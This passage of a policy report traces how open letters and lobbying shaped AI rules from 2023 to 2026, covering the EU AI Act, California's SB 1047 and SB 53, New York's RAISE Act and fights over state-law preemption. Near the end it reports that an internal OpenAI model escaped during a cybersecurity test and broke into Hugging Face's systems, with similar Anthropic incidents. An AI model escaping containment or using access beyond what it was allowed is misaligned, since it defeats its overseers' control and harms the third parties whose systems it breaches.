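The most direct evidence of the letter's effect is an April 2023 statement by a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act. They disagreed with the letter's more alarmist claims but shared its central message that AI needed serious political attention. The letter's signatories did not get the pause they asked for, and there is no evidence that they slowed any laboratory. They did get some of the other measures they requested, and the letter plausibly contributed by drawing attention to the subject.

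On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement saying that preventing AI from causing human extinction should be "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists. Microsoft executives also signed, but no leader of Meta did.

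Laboratory heads who would not stop training models could sign this sentence because it committed them to nothing. Almost any government action on AI safety would also be consistent with it. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said the next day that his government was looking at the question very carefully, and a week later he announced that Britain would host an AI safety summit. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in her annual speech to the European Parliament that September. But Sunak had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in person six days before they published it, so private contact may explain the summit just as well. The signatories got part of what they wanted, since Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes around the time of the summit. It is plausible that the statement influenced policy, but although officials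 showed that they had read it, they did not say that it had changed a decision.

### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made promises about AI at the White House. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft, make it easier for outsiders to report flaws, develop watermarks, and publish their systems' capabilities and limits. The document names no penalty for breaking a promise.

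The wording was loose enough for companies with opposite business models to accept. Meta, which had released its open-weight model Llama 2 three days earlier, could still promise that companies would release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered".

These commitments differ from a coalition letter because the government asked for them. The president and vice president summoned four of the chief executives in May, and the White House said in its July announcement that it was already preparing an executive order. When Biden issued the order in October, the White House said that it built on the work behind the commitments. The order required developers of models above the 10^26 threshold to give the government their safety test results, which turned part of a voluntary promise into a reporting duty.

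The companies had not asked for a rule, so the outcome can be judged only by comparing their promises with the order. By that measure, they partly won. Their influence is documented, but the evidence mostly shows that the administration used the commitments as a starting point for its own policy. The gain ended when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The commitments lasted longer in state politics, where the sponsor of a California bill argued that he was only writing the companies' own promises into law.

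### The openness statement and the report on open weights

Some researchers and companies worried that fear of extinction would lead governments to restrict open-weight models. They signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published on 31 October, the day after the executive order and the day before the British summit opened. They argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and that hasty regulation could concentrate power in a few companies. Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023) called the week of the summit an important moment in the debate.

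The 1,821 signatories were unusually diverse. They included the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, Corynne McSherry of EFF and France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. Others had a direct commercial interest, including three people from the French AI company Mistral, two Meta research leaders and a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The signatories acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open models, which may be why they asked for investment in openness and did not oppose any particular rule.

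The executive order had already told the Commerce Department to consult the public about open weights, so the statement cannot have caused the consultation. During the consultation, in March 2024, Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology published a joint letter urging the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" before regulating the publication of open models. The department received more than 300 comments. On 30 July 2024 its telecommunications agency recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being, but collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

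The agency's main test was marginal risk, the danger an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Academic researchers had been developing this test for months, and it fits the evidence better than a general argument for openness does. The defenders of open models won and plausibly influenced the result, though the researchers and formal comments probably mattered more than the statement. Meta gained the most among large companies because it was then the leading American publisher of open weights.

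### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. Software for screening job applicants, for instance, would face strict rules. A model that could be used both to write poems and to make hiring decisions did not fit this scheme. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to regulate such models directly. Its text would have required every developer of a "foundation model", including open-source models, to identify and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy.

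Two weeks later more than 150 executives signed an open letter against this approach. They came from companies such as Airbus, Renault, Siemens and Heineken, most of which would buy AI models rather than build them. They argued that the rules would impose disproportionate costs and liability, and push developers and investors out of Europe. They wanted the law to state broad principles and leave the details to an expert body. Yann LeCun of Meta also signed, as did Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become an adviser to Mistral and held shares in it.

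In November the governments of France, Germany and Italy took a similar position. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, with no penalties at first, and wanted the law to regulate uses of AI instead of the underlying technology. Barrot had signed the openness statement less than three weeks earlier. Because the three countries had enough influence in the Council to endanger the whole law, talks on the subject stalled.

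Negotiators reached a deal on the Act in December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, must also evaluate those models, reduce serious risks, report incidents, and protect the models against theft. Developers of open models are exempt from the documentation duties but not from those on copyright and training data, and they lose the exemption if their model poses systemic risk.

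The executives got much lighter duties for most models than Parliament had wanted, and an expert body, the Commission's AI Office. The three governments got codes of practice that companies can use to show compliance. Neither group got its main request, because the duties are binding, apply to the models themselves and carry fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

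The executives got part of what they wanted and plausibly influenced the outcome, mostly through governments that agreed with them. Others pushed in the same direction. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had privately lobbied EU officials in 2022 against treating its general-purpose systems as high-risk. In July 2023 GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and other groups asked for lighter treatment of open-source development, which plausibly contributed to the exemption. Mistral gained from both changes because its open models at the time were well below the systemic-risk threshold. Companies campaigned again in 2025 to delay parts of the Act.

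### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement. Another was Encode Justice, a youth group that had joined the Future of Life Institute in October 2023 in calling for AI licensing, which the bill did not include.

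An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) describes the June 2024 version of the bill, which would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and adopt a safety protocol. The protocol would have to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not create an unreasonable risk of a critical harm, such as a biological weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. A new Frontier Model Division would oversee the system, and outside auditors would check compliance from 2028. The attorney general could seek penalties of 10% of the cost of developing the model, and 30% for later violations.

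The committee opened its analysis by quoting "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter in which current and former AI company employees wrote that companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. The committee used the letter to explain why the bill was needed. The letter gave the bill's supporters testimony from inside the companies, but it did not prompt the bill, which was four months old by then.

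### The investors' letters

Wiener narrowed the bill in June, about a week before the best-known letter against it appeared. The new text only required developers to be able to shut down models they still controlled. Developers of open models had feared that they would have to be able to switch off copies on other people's computers. Y Combinator, an investor in young startups, published the open letter with a group of AI founders, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024). The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) counted more than 130 startup founders among the signatories.

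They claimed that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse. The bill required companies to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Wiener (2024) replied that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake about a model's risks would not be a crime. He also complained that he had asked Y Combinator for comments in 2023 and was still waiting for detailed proposals.

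In August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, objected that executives would have to sign certificates swearing to the likely size of harms nobody could yet measure. It argued that executives might list every imaginable danger to protect themselves, which would make the certificates useless.

The firm's case on startups was weaker. It wrote that even young companies routinely spent more than $100 million on training, but its evidence was that some had raised that much from investors, not that they had spent it on one model. It did find a gap in the bill, which also covered anyone who fine-tuned (further trained) a large model with enough computing power, whatever the cost. It compared the thresholds to the 1990s export limits on fast computers, which would now cover a smartphone.

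The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047*, from another group of opponents, made nearly the reverse complaint about the thresholds. It pointed out that computing gets cheaper, so a competitor might train an equally capable model six months later for less than $100 million and escape the law. This is a sound objection to a cost threshold, but it suggests that the bill would have covered too few models, not too many.

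The signatories of the R Street letter and other defenders of open models had a stronger objection on liability. A company that runs a closed model can monitor how customers use it and cut off anyone who misuses it, but a company that publishes the weights cannot. The same duty to prevent catastrophic misuse is therefore harder for Meta to meet than for OpenAI. Mozilla (2024), with the open-model developers EleutherAI and Hugging Face, also raised concerns about harm to open-source development.

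### Anthropic's list and the August amendments

On 23 July Anthropic wrote to the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill if lawmakers made a list of changes. Anthropic (2024) wanted the state to require companies to publish safety protocols and be honest about them, without prescribing their contents. Under this proposal, after a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the company was liable. Anthropic reasoned that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so a new agency might well require the wrong ones.

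Wiener announced amendments on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, summarised the main ones in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table compares them with earlier requests.

| Amendment | Earlier request | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties only after harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic: little enforcement before harm | Mostly, although courts could still issue injunctions |
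| No Frontier Model Division | Anthropic: abolish it | Partly, because an existing agency took over its main duties |
| No penalty of perjury | Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz and Anthropic | Fully |
| "Reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance", with the protocol's quality as a factor | Anthropic proposed the factor; Andreessen Horowitz called the old phrase vague | Fully |
| Shutdown and deletion no longer named as remedies | Andreessen Horowitz objected to both; Anthropic objected to deletion | Mostly |
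| No duties for anyone who spends under $10 million on fine-tuning | Anthropic: $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Mostly |
| No uniform price schedule for models and computing | Anthropic: delete it | Fully |
| Specific tests recorded before release, not before training | Anthropic: detailed plans before training are impractical | Mostly |
| Redacted safety protocols published | Anthropic: publish them | Fully |

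Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Some changes might have come anyway, because he had promised the privacy committee in June to keep working on the enforcement and whistleblower provisions.

Anthropic probably did better than the other companies because it told lawmakers what to change. A Meta manager told the Los Angeles Times that the bill was "a really hard bill to red line and fix", and Wiener had received no detailed proposals from the two investors when he wrote to them in July. In earlier disputes, NIST and the EPA had also accepted specific corrections but not general objections.

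Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI thought the changes appeased a couple of leading companies and did little for universities and open-source developers. He had a point about liability, but the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning protected nearly everyone who adapts open models.

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Lawmakers had not accepted its requests to drop identity checks on large cloud customers or lengthen the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and had not narrowed the whistleblower protections as much as it wanted. Anthropic thought the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs but was not certain, which was much weaker support than it had promised if lawmakers accepted all its requests.

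### The final letters and the veto

OpenAI opposed the bill on the same day. OpenAI (2024) argued that Congress and federal agencies should regulate frontier models, because biological and nuclear risks are national security questions and a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Wiener answered that the company had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was slightly unfair, since OpenAI had objected to giving state agencies power over safety protocols, although it had not proposed any amendment. Both cited the White House commitments, Wiener as evidence that the companies could easily meet the bill's requirements and OpenAI as evidence that federal policy was already working.

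Google and Meta also wrote against the bill, and eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom asking him to veto it. In September more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, many of them disagreeing with their own employers, asked him to sign it. They thought the most powerful models might soon make it easier to build biological weapons or attack infrastructure.

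The legislature passed the bill despite the letters against it. The Assembly approved it 49 to 15 (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), and the Senate gave final approval 29 to 9 (Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). Opposition had grown since the spring, when the Senate approved a stricter version 32 to 1. The 49 votes in the Assembly were five short of the number needed to override a veto.

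Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September and gave three main reasons (Newsom, 2024). He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might become just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Finally, he wanted regulation to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

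Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that he disagreed with those who saw no role for California in national security risks from AI, and that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did not act. His objection to the threshold resembles the complaints of Andreessen Horowitz and the R Street coalition that the numbers were arbitrary. But the investors wanted the state to regulate fewer developers, while Newsom's reasoning, taken literally, would lead to a broader bill that regulated more of them.

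Newsom's public remarks are better evidence that the bill's opponents influenced him. Twelve days before the veto, he told a technology conference that he was worried about the bill's chilling effect, particularly on the open-source community. Mozilla, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had all raised that concern, though he left it out of his veto message. Other factors also favoured a veto. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) described an intense lobbying campaign by the industry. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, had opposed the bill, and Newsom could point to more than a dozen narrower AI bills he had signed that month.

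Newsom's veto gave the investors, startups, OpenAI, Google and Meta the outcome they wanted. Their letters plausibly influenced him, though the evidence is weakest for OpenAI's because he rejected its central claim. Meta and the investors in open-model startups probably gained most, since the liability rules would have burdened them more than companies with closed models. The employees who asked Newsom to sign the bill were unsuccessful. Anthropic had a documented influence on the August text, but its amendments had no immediate effect because of the veto.

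Many of the ideas in Anthropic's list reappeared in SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's next bill. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a group of academics and other experts to advise on frontier models. Wiener's office said he based SB 53 on their work and on the companies' voluntary commitments. Anthropic endorsed the bill because it relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, penalises false statements about them, and gives some employees whistleblower protection.

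SB 53 also gives companies 15 days to report most serious safety incidents, the period Anthropic had requested in July 2024 instead of 72 hours. Anthropic may have influenced the deadline, although others may have suggested the same period. Lawmakers left out what Anthropic had called the core of its proposal, which would have made a company share liability for a catastrophe if a poor safety protocol had contributed to it.

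## Delaying the EU AI Act and blocking state AI laws, 2025 and 2026

Companies campaigned to delay the EU AI Act in 2025 because its main duties were about to take effect. The Act came into force in August 2024 with staggered deadlines. Developers of general-purpose models had to comply from 2 August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, would apply a year later, or in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In the same months, American companies asked Congress for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The European companies got a shorter delay than they had requested, and only for part of the Act. The Senate rejected the American proposal by 99 votes to 1.

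### The letter to stop the clock

The high-risk rules require documentation, human oversight and suitable training data, but leave the details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write. The law presumes that a company following such a standard complies. Without one, a company has to guess what compliance requires. By the spring of 2025, both the standards and a code of practice for general-purpose models were late.

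Governments proposed a postponement before the executives did. At a meeting of ministers in early June, Poland suggested a pause and Czechia wanted to postpone all provisions not yet in force by two years. Germany was "very open" to extending the deadlines (Table.Media, *AI Act*, 2025). Spain's minister preferred "synchronizing our clocks" to a pause. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said the EU should not rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards were not ready (IAPP, *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*). The US Chamber of Commerce strongly supported a delay (Helzer and Torres, 2025). Later that month, dozens of start-ups and investors, including Synthesia and Lovable, published a letter calling for a pause (Sifted, *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act*).

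On 3 July 2025 the heads of 44 companies wrote to the Commission, according to SiliconANGLE's *Europe's biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU's landmark AI Act* (2025), but the copy published by the EU AI Champions Initiative lists 58 names. Most signatories run companies that use AI, such as Airbus, BNP Paribas, Carrefour and Mercedes-Benz, but Mistral and Black Forest Labs develop models. General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, leads the initiative.

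The executives requested a two-year "clock-stop" on both the high-risk rules and the duties for general-purpose models, to allow time for compliance and for "further simplification of the new rules". The second aim explains much of the opposition, because if lawmakers rewrite the rules during the pause, the original rules may never take effect.

A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied the next day that there would be no pause and no grace period, but this left room for a later delay. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* took the reply as the end of the speculation, while Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* added the words "at this stage". According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Virkkunen had told Politico that the Commission would decide by the end of August whether to delay the high-risk rules,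 depending on the standards.

On 9 July, 43 organisations and nine individual experts wrote to the Commission to oppose any delay. The signatories of EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) included Amnesty International, Access Now and the consumer organisation BEUC. They pointed out that an earlier "simplification" package had greatly weakened the EU's corporate sustainability laws. They also accused companies of being mainly responsible for the late standards, which the companies were citing as a reason to wait. If true, this would badly damage the executives' case, but the signatories gave no source. Their complaint that companies have too much influence over the standards bodies is better supported, since company engineers do much of the drafting.

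### What the EU granted

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025, after the Commission published the code of practice in July. In September Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, called for a pause in the high-risk stage until its drawbacks were better understood. His 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness had already influenced the Commission's plans to simplify EU law.

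On 19 November, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a bill to amend many parts of the AI Act, proposed delaying the high-risk rules. They would apply six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were ready, or 12 months after for AI in regulated products. If the tools were never ready, the rules would still apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

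CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, preferred to make those two final dates fixed deadlines so that companies could plan around them. The member states took the same position on 13 March 2026, and two committees of the European Parliament followed five days later, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing by Parliament's research service (Niestadt, 2026). Telecommunications companies had asked for a full year after the standards were ready but did not get it. The Council approved the final law on 29 June. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

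| Duties | Original date | Date after a two-year pause | New date | Delay granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | August 2027 | Unchanged | None |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | August 2028 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | August 2029 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Companies that already sold generative AI got four more months, until 2 December 2026, to start marking AI-generated content. CCIA Europe had wanted a year. Lawmakers also added bans, effective the same day, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

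Opponents of the omnibus had some success too. The Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems in high-risk areas that the companies themselves judge to be low-risk. Civil-society groups wrote to lawmakers in February 2026 asking them to keep the requirement, and both the Council and the parliamentary committees restored a simpler version.

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because, it said, the changes were technical and left no real options to compare. Critics objected, reasonably, since keeping the original date was an option. The Commission estimated that the later deadlines for high-risk AI systems would save businesses €68 million to €204 million a year in administrative costs. That is a small saving given that the executives had described the rules as a threat to Europe's AI ambitions, but the estimate leaves out any products that companies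 might have abandoned because of the rules.

### Why the EU agreed to wait

Late standards best explain the delay. The Commission gave them as a main reason, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reported that some were still going through final approval when the law passed in 2026. Without an amendment, companies would have had to follow the high-risk rules that August with no finished standards. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP that Voss and others had warned during the original negotiations that the deadlines were too short.

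Member states, like companies, had reason to want a delay. Several had not yet appointed the enforcement authorities the Act required, and the Commission listed this as another reason for its proposal.

American pressure may have contributed to the delay. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act*, mentioned "mounting pressure from the US government" as part of the background in June 2025. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later said that the EU would have to drop its digital rules if it wanted lower tariffs on steel and aluminium, according to SOMO's *The United States*. But the duties for general-purpose models, which bind the largest American AI developers most directly, took effect on time. Most of the relief went to users and makers of high-risk systems, including many European manufacturers, banks and insurers. If American pressure had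 been the main cause, the Commission would probably have delayed the duties for general-purpose models instead.

The Commission also received 513 responses to a call for evidence in September and October 2025. Several business representatives asked for a new timetable for the high-risk rules, and campaign groups opposed one. Small companies mostly wanted guidance and support, not changes to the law. The Commission said its consultations had revealed the problems, but did not mention the executives' letter.

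The executives got part of what they asked for, and they plausibly influenced the outcome. Their letter publicly supported a delay that Virkkunen had suggested a month earlier and several governments already wanted, so the EU would probably have postponed the high-risk rules without it. Companies such as Philips, Siemens Energy and Axa gained more time to comply with rules that may apply to their products or decisions. Mistral did not get the pause it had requested for general-purpose models. Large American software companies that sell high-risk systems also benefited, although they had not signed the letter.

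### The proposal to bar state AI laws

In the United States, companies faced the opposite problem, because Congress had passed no general AI law and the states were writing their own. In May 2025, House Republicans added a provision to President Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. This was an unusual form of preemption because there was no federal standard to replace the state laws. The House passed the bill that month.

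Technology companies argued for the moratorium mainly through trade associations and private lobbying. They said developers could not comply with fifty different sets of rules and American companies would fall behind Chinese ones. The US Chamber of Commerce supported the moratorium. S&P Global (2025) reported that CCIA put the federal savings from a ten-year moratorium at $600 billion, but CCIA represents some of the companies that would have benefited.

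The opposition was broader and included more public officials. On 16 May, 40 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to congressional leaders that the moratorium would leave consumers without protection. More than 100 advocacy groups, universities and other organisations also sent a letter, as did 260 state legislators from all fifty states in early June. In late June, 17 Republican governors asked their party's leaders in Congress to remove the provision. The AI industry was also divided. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in the New York Times that a ten-year moratorium was far too blunt.

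Senate Republicans tried to save the provision by making it a condition of federal broadband money. On 29 June Ted Cruz, its main sponsor, agreed on a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. Tennessee had passed a voice and likeness law to protect musicians, and its Republican attorney general had signed the May letter. Blackburn abandoned the compromise the next day, saying that it could still let technology companies exploit children, and proposed to remove the moratorium.

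On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* attributes the provision's defeat to opposition from state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans. The margin exaggerates how unpopular the idea was, because Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost. A few Republicans had decided the outcome before the vote.

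The supporters of the moratorium lost, and there is no evidence that their arguments influenced the outcome. The attorneys general, governors and legislators who opposed it got what they wanted and plausibly influenced the outcome. Blackburn's reason matched theirs, although she did not credit a particular letter.

### The executive order and the bills that followed

*Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) describes how House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill in November 2025. Trump supported them on social media. Attorneys general from 36 states and territories objected in another letter, and the text published in December included neither preemption nor the GAIN AI Act.

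Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. States whose laws the administration considers "onerous" would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. The order also told White House advisers to draft a law for Congress. According to DC Journal's *AI regulatory governance in 2026*, that draft was to leave alone state laws on child safety and on states' own purchases of AI.

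The order cannot override a state law. Only the Constitution, a federal statute or a valid regulation under a statute can, and the task force still has to persuade a judge that one of these does. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, has argued this at each step, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal regulation would preempt laws such as Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no such authority.

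Federal pressure may still have worked in Colorado. The state passed a law in 2024 to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mostly on notifying people. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits do not fully explain the replacement, since Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, and local businesses had wanted changes ever since. The White House also pressed Republican allies in Florida and Utah directly, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

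In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and asked Congress to turn it into law by the end of the year, according to the law firm Proskauer. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes a remarkable shift after the announcement among Trump's officials, who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI.

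Sponsors of the next bills offered safety rules in exchange for preemption. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required developers of frontier models to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, and would have restricted state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good.

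Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, protect minors and regulate the businesses that use AI. In November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a floor, so that they would override only weaker state laws. That would protect California's rules but give companies much less of the uniformity they want.

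As of early December 2026, the FRONTIER Act was still in committee and no federal statute generally barred states from regulating AI. Democrats will control the House from January, which makes a broad ban on state AI laws less likely. The companies that asked for such a ban have so far failed to get it. They may have influenced the executive order, which adopted their argument about a patchwork of state rules, but an order that threatens lawsuits is much weaker than a ban.

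### The state laws that some laboratories accepted

While trade associations were trying to block state AI laws, several leading laboratories accepted two state laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, the disclosure law that followed the veto of SB 1047, has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, shortly after Trump's order. It overlaps with much of SB 53 and takes effect in 2027.

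Lawmakers weakened both bills before they were signed. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire independent auditors. The legislature removed that requirement in September 2025, so the public has to rely mostly on what the companies say about themselves.

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill in June 2025, but Hochul agreed to sign it only if lawmakers made changes.

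| Subject | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | As agreed with Hochul |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | Ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban; developers publish and follow a safety framework |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine for later violations | $30 million | $3 million |
| Companies covered | Set by spending on computing power | Set by annual revenue above $500 million |
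| Reporting of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |

The ban was the most important loss, because it was the only provision that could have kept a model off the market. The remaining provisions mostly require companies to disclose their precautions and follow them. In return, New York gained a new office to oversee developers.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Meta and OpenAI reacted favourably when Governor Newsom signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the RAISE Act while continuing to ask for a federal law. The largest laboratories had already promised to publish safety frameworks, so the laws placed little extra burden on them. New York's final text is also close enough to California's that one compliance programme can cover most of both. Alex Bores, the Assembly member who wrote the RAISE Act, told Tech Brew (*Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI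 laws*, 2025) that state lawmakers had worked together to make their laws somewhat uniform. He added that the real question was whether Congress was solving the problem.

OpenAI's position was less consistent than its support suggests. A political fund whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz was attacking Bores's campaign for Congress. Companies also fought other state bills. A 2025 California bill would have required developers to test systems used in hiring and housing for discrimination, but its author postponed the vote. A supporter of the bill told SOMO that she counted roughly 100 lobbyists at the Capitol in the last days of the session, and that about half were there to defeat it.

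The laboratories got lighter laws in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but not the federal standard they preferred. Companies were lobbying for the cuts when lawmakers made them, so their influence is plausible, but no joint letter is known to have caused the cuts. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta got rules they could already meet, and smaller developers are exempt from most of the duties.

### Why delay succeeded and a ban failed

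Delaying the AI Act let EU governments keep all their powers under it and gave them more time to prepare to use them. The moratorium on state AI laws would have taken power away from state attorneys general, governors and legislators, who wrote to Congress to oppose it. They included 17 Republican governors, whom Republican senators could not dismiss as easily as a consumer group.

The companies' practical argument was also much stronger in Europe. Anyone could check that the standards were missing, and even officials who supported the Act accepted that this was a problem. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP, warned in 2025 that a long delay could deprive the law of momentum, yet he helped lead Parliament's work on the omnibus. The American companies were warning about the future cost of laws that mostly did not exist yet, and they offered no federal protection in exchange. Blackburn wanted to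 protect children and musicians, and she was not convinced that the compromise would do so.

Procedure also mattered. After the Commission proposed a delay, the Council and Parliament agreed quickly because the unfinished rules would otherwise have taken effect in August 2026. In Congress, failure to agree left the state laws in place. Obernolte and Trahan's bill is closer to the European bargain because it would give companies uniform rules in a few areas and give the public federal safety requirements in return.

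## The open-weights and pacing letters of 2026

In July 2026 Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, and the Trump administration was deciding how much control it wanted over new AI models before their release. On 24 July technology companies published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", a letter asking policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. On 28 July more than a thousand employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the government to help create the means to slow AI development.

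### Break-ins and a Chinese rival

On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order on the catastrophic risks of AI. The order lets the government obtain access to certain models in the 30 days before their release, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Companies take part voluntarily, but that summer they had reasons to cooperate. According to Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026), Anthropic had to shut down two versions of its Mythos model, and OpenAI delayed its newest models while officials finished the testing rules. Willison thought it was reasonable to fear limits on open-weight models too, given what had happened to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

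In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models had escaped during a cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. Anthropic disclosed similar incidents from 30 July, after both appeals appeared.

The Chinese developer Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes the model's release as the trigger for the companies' letter. According to the trade site PPC Land, reports appeared around 20 July that parts of the administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models.

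### What the companies asked for

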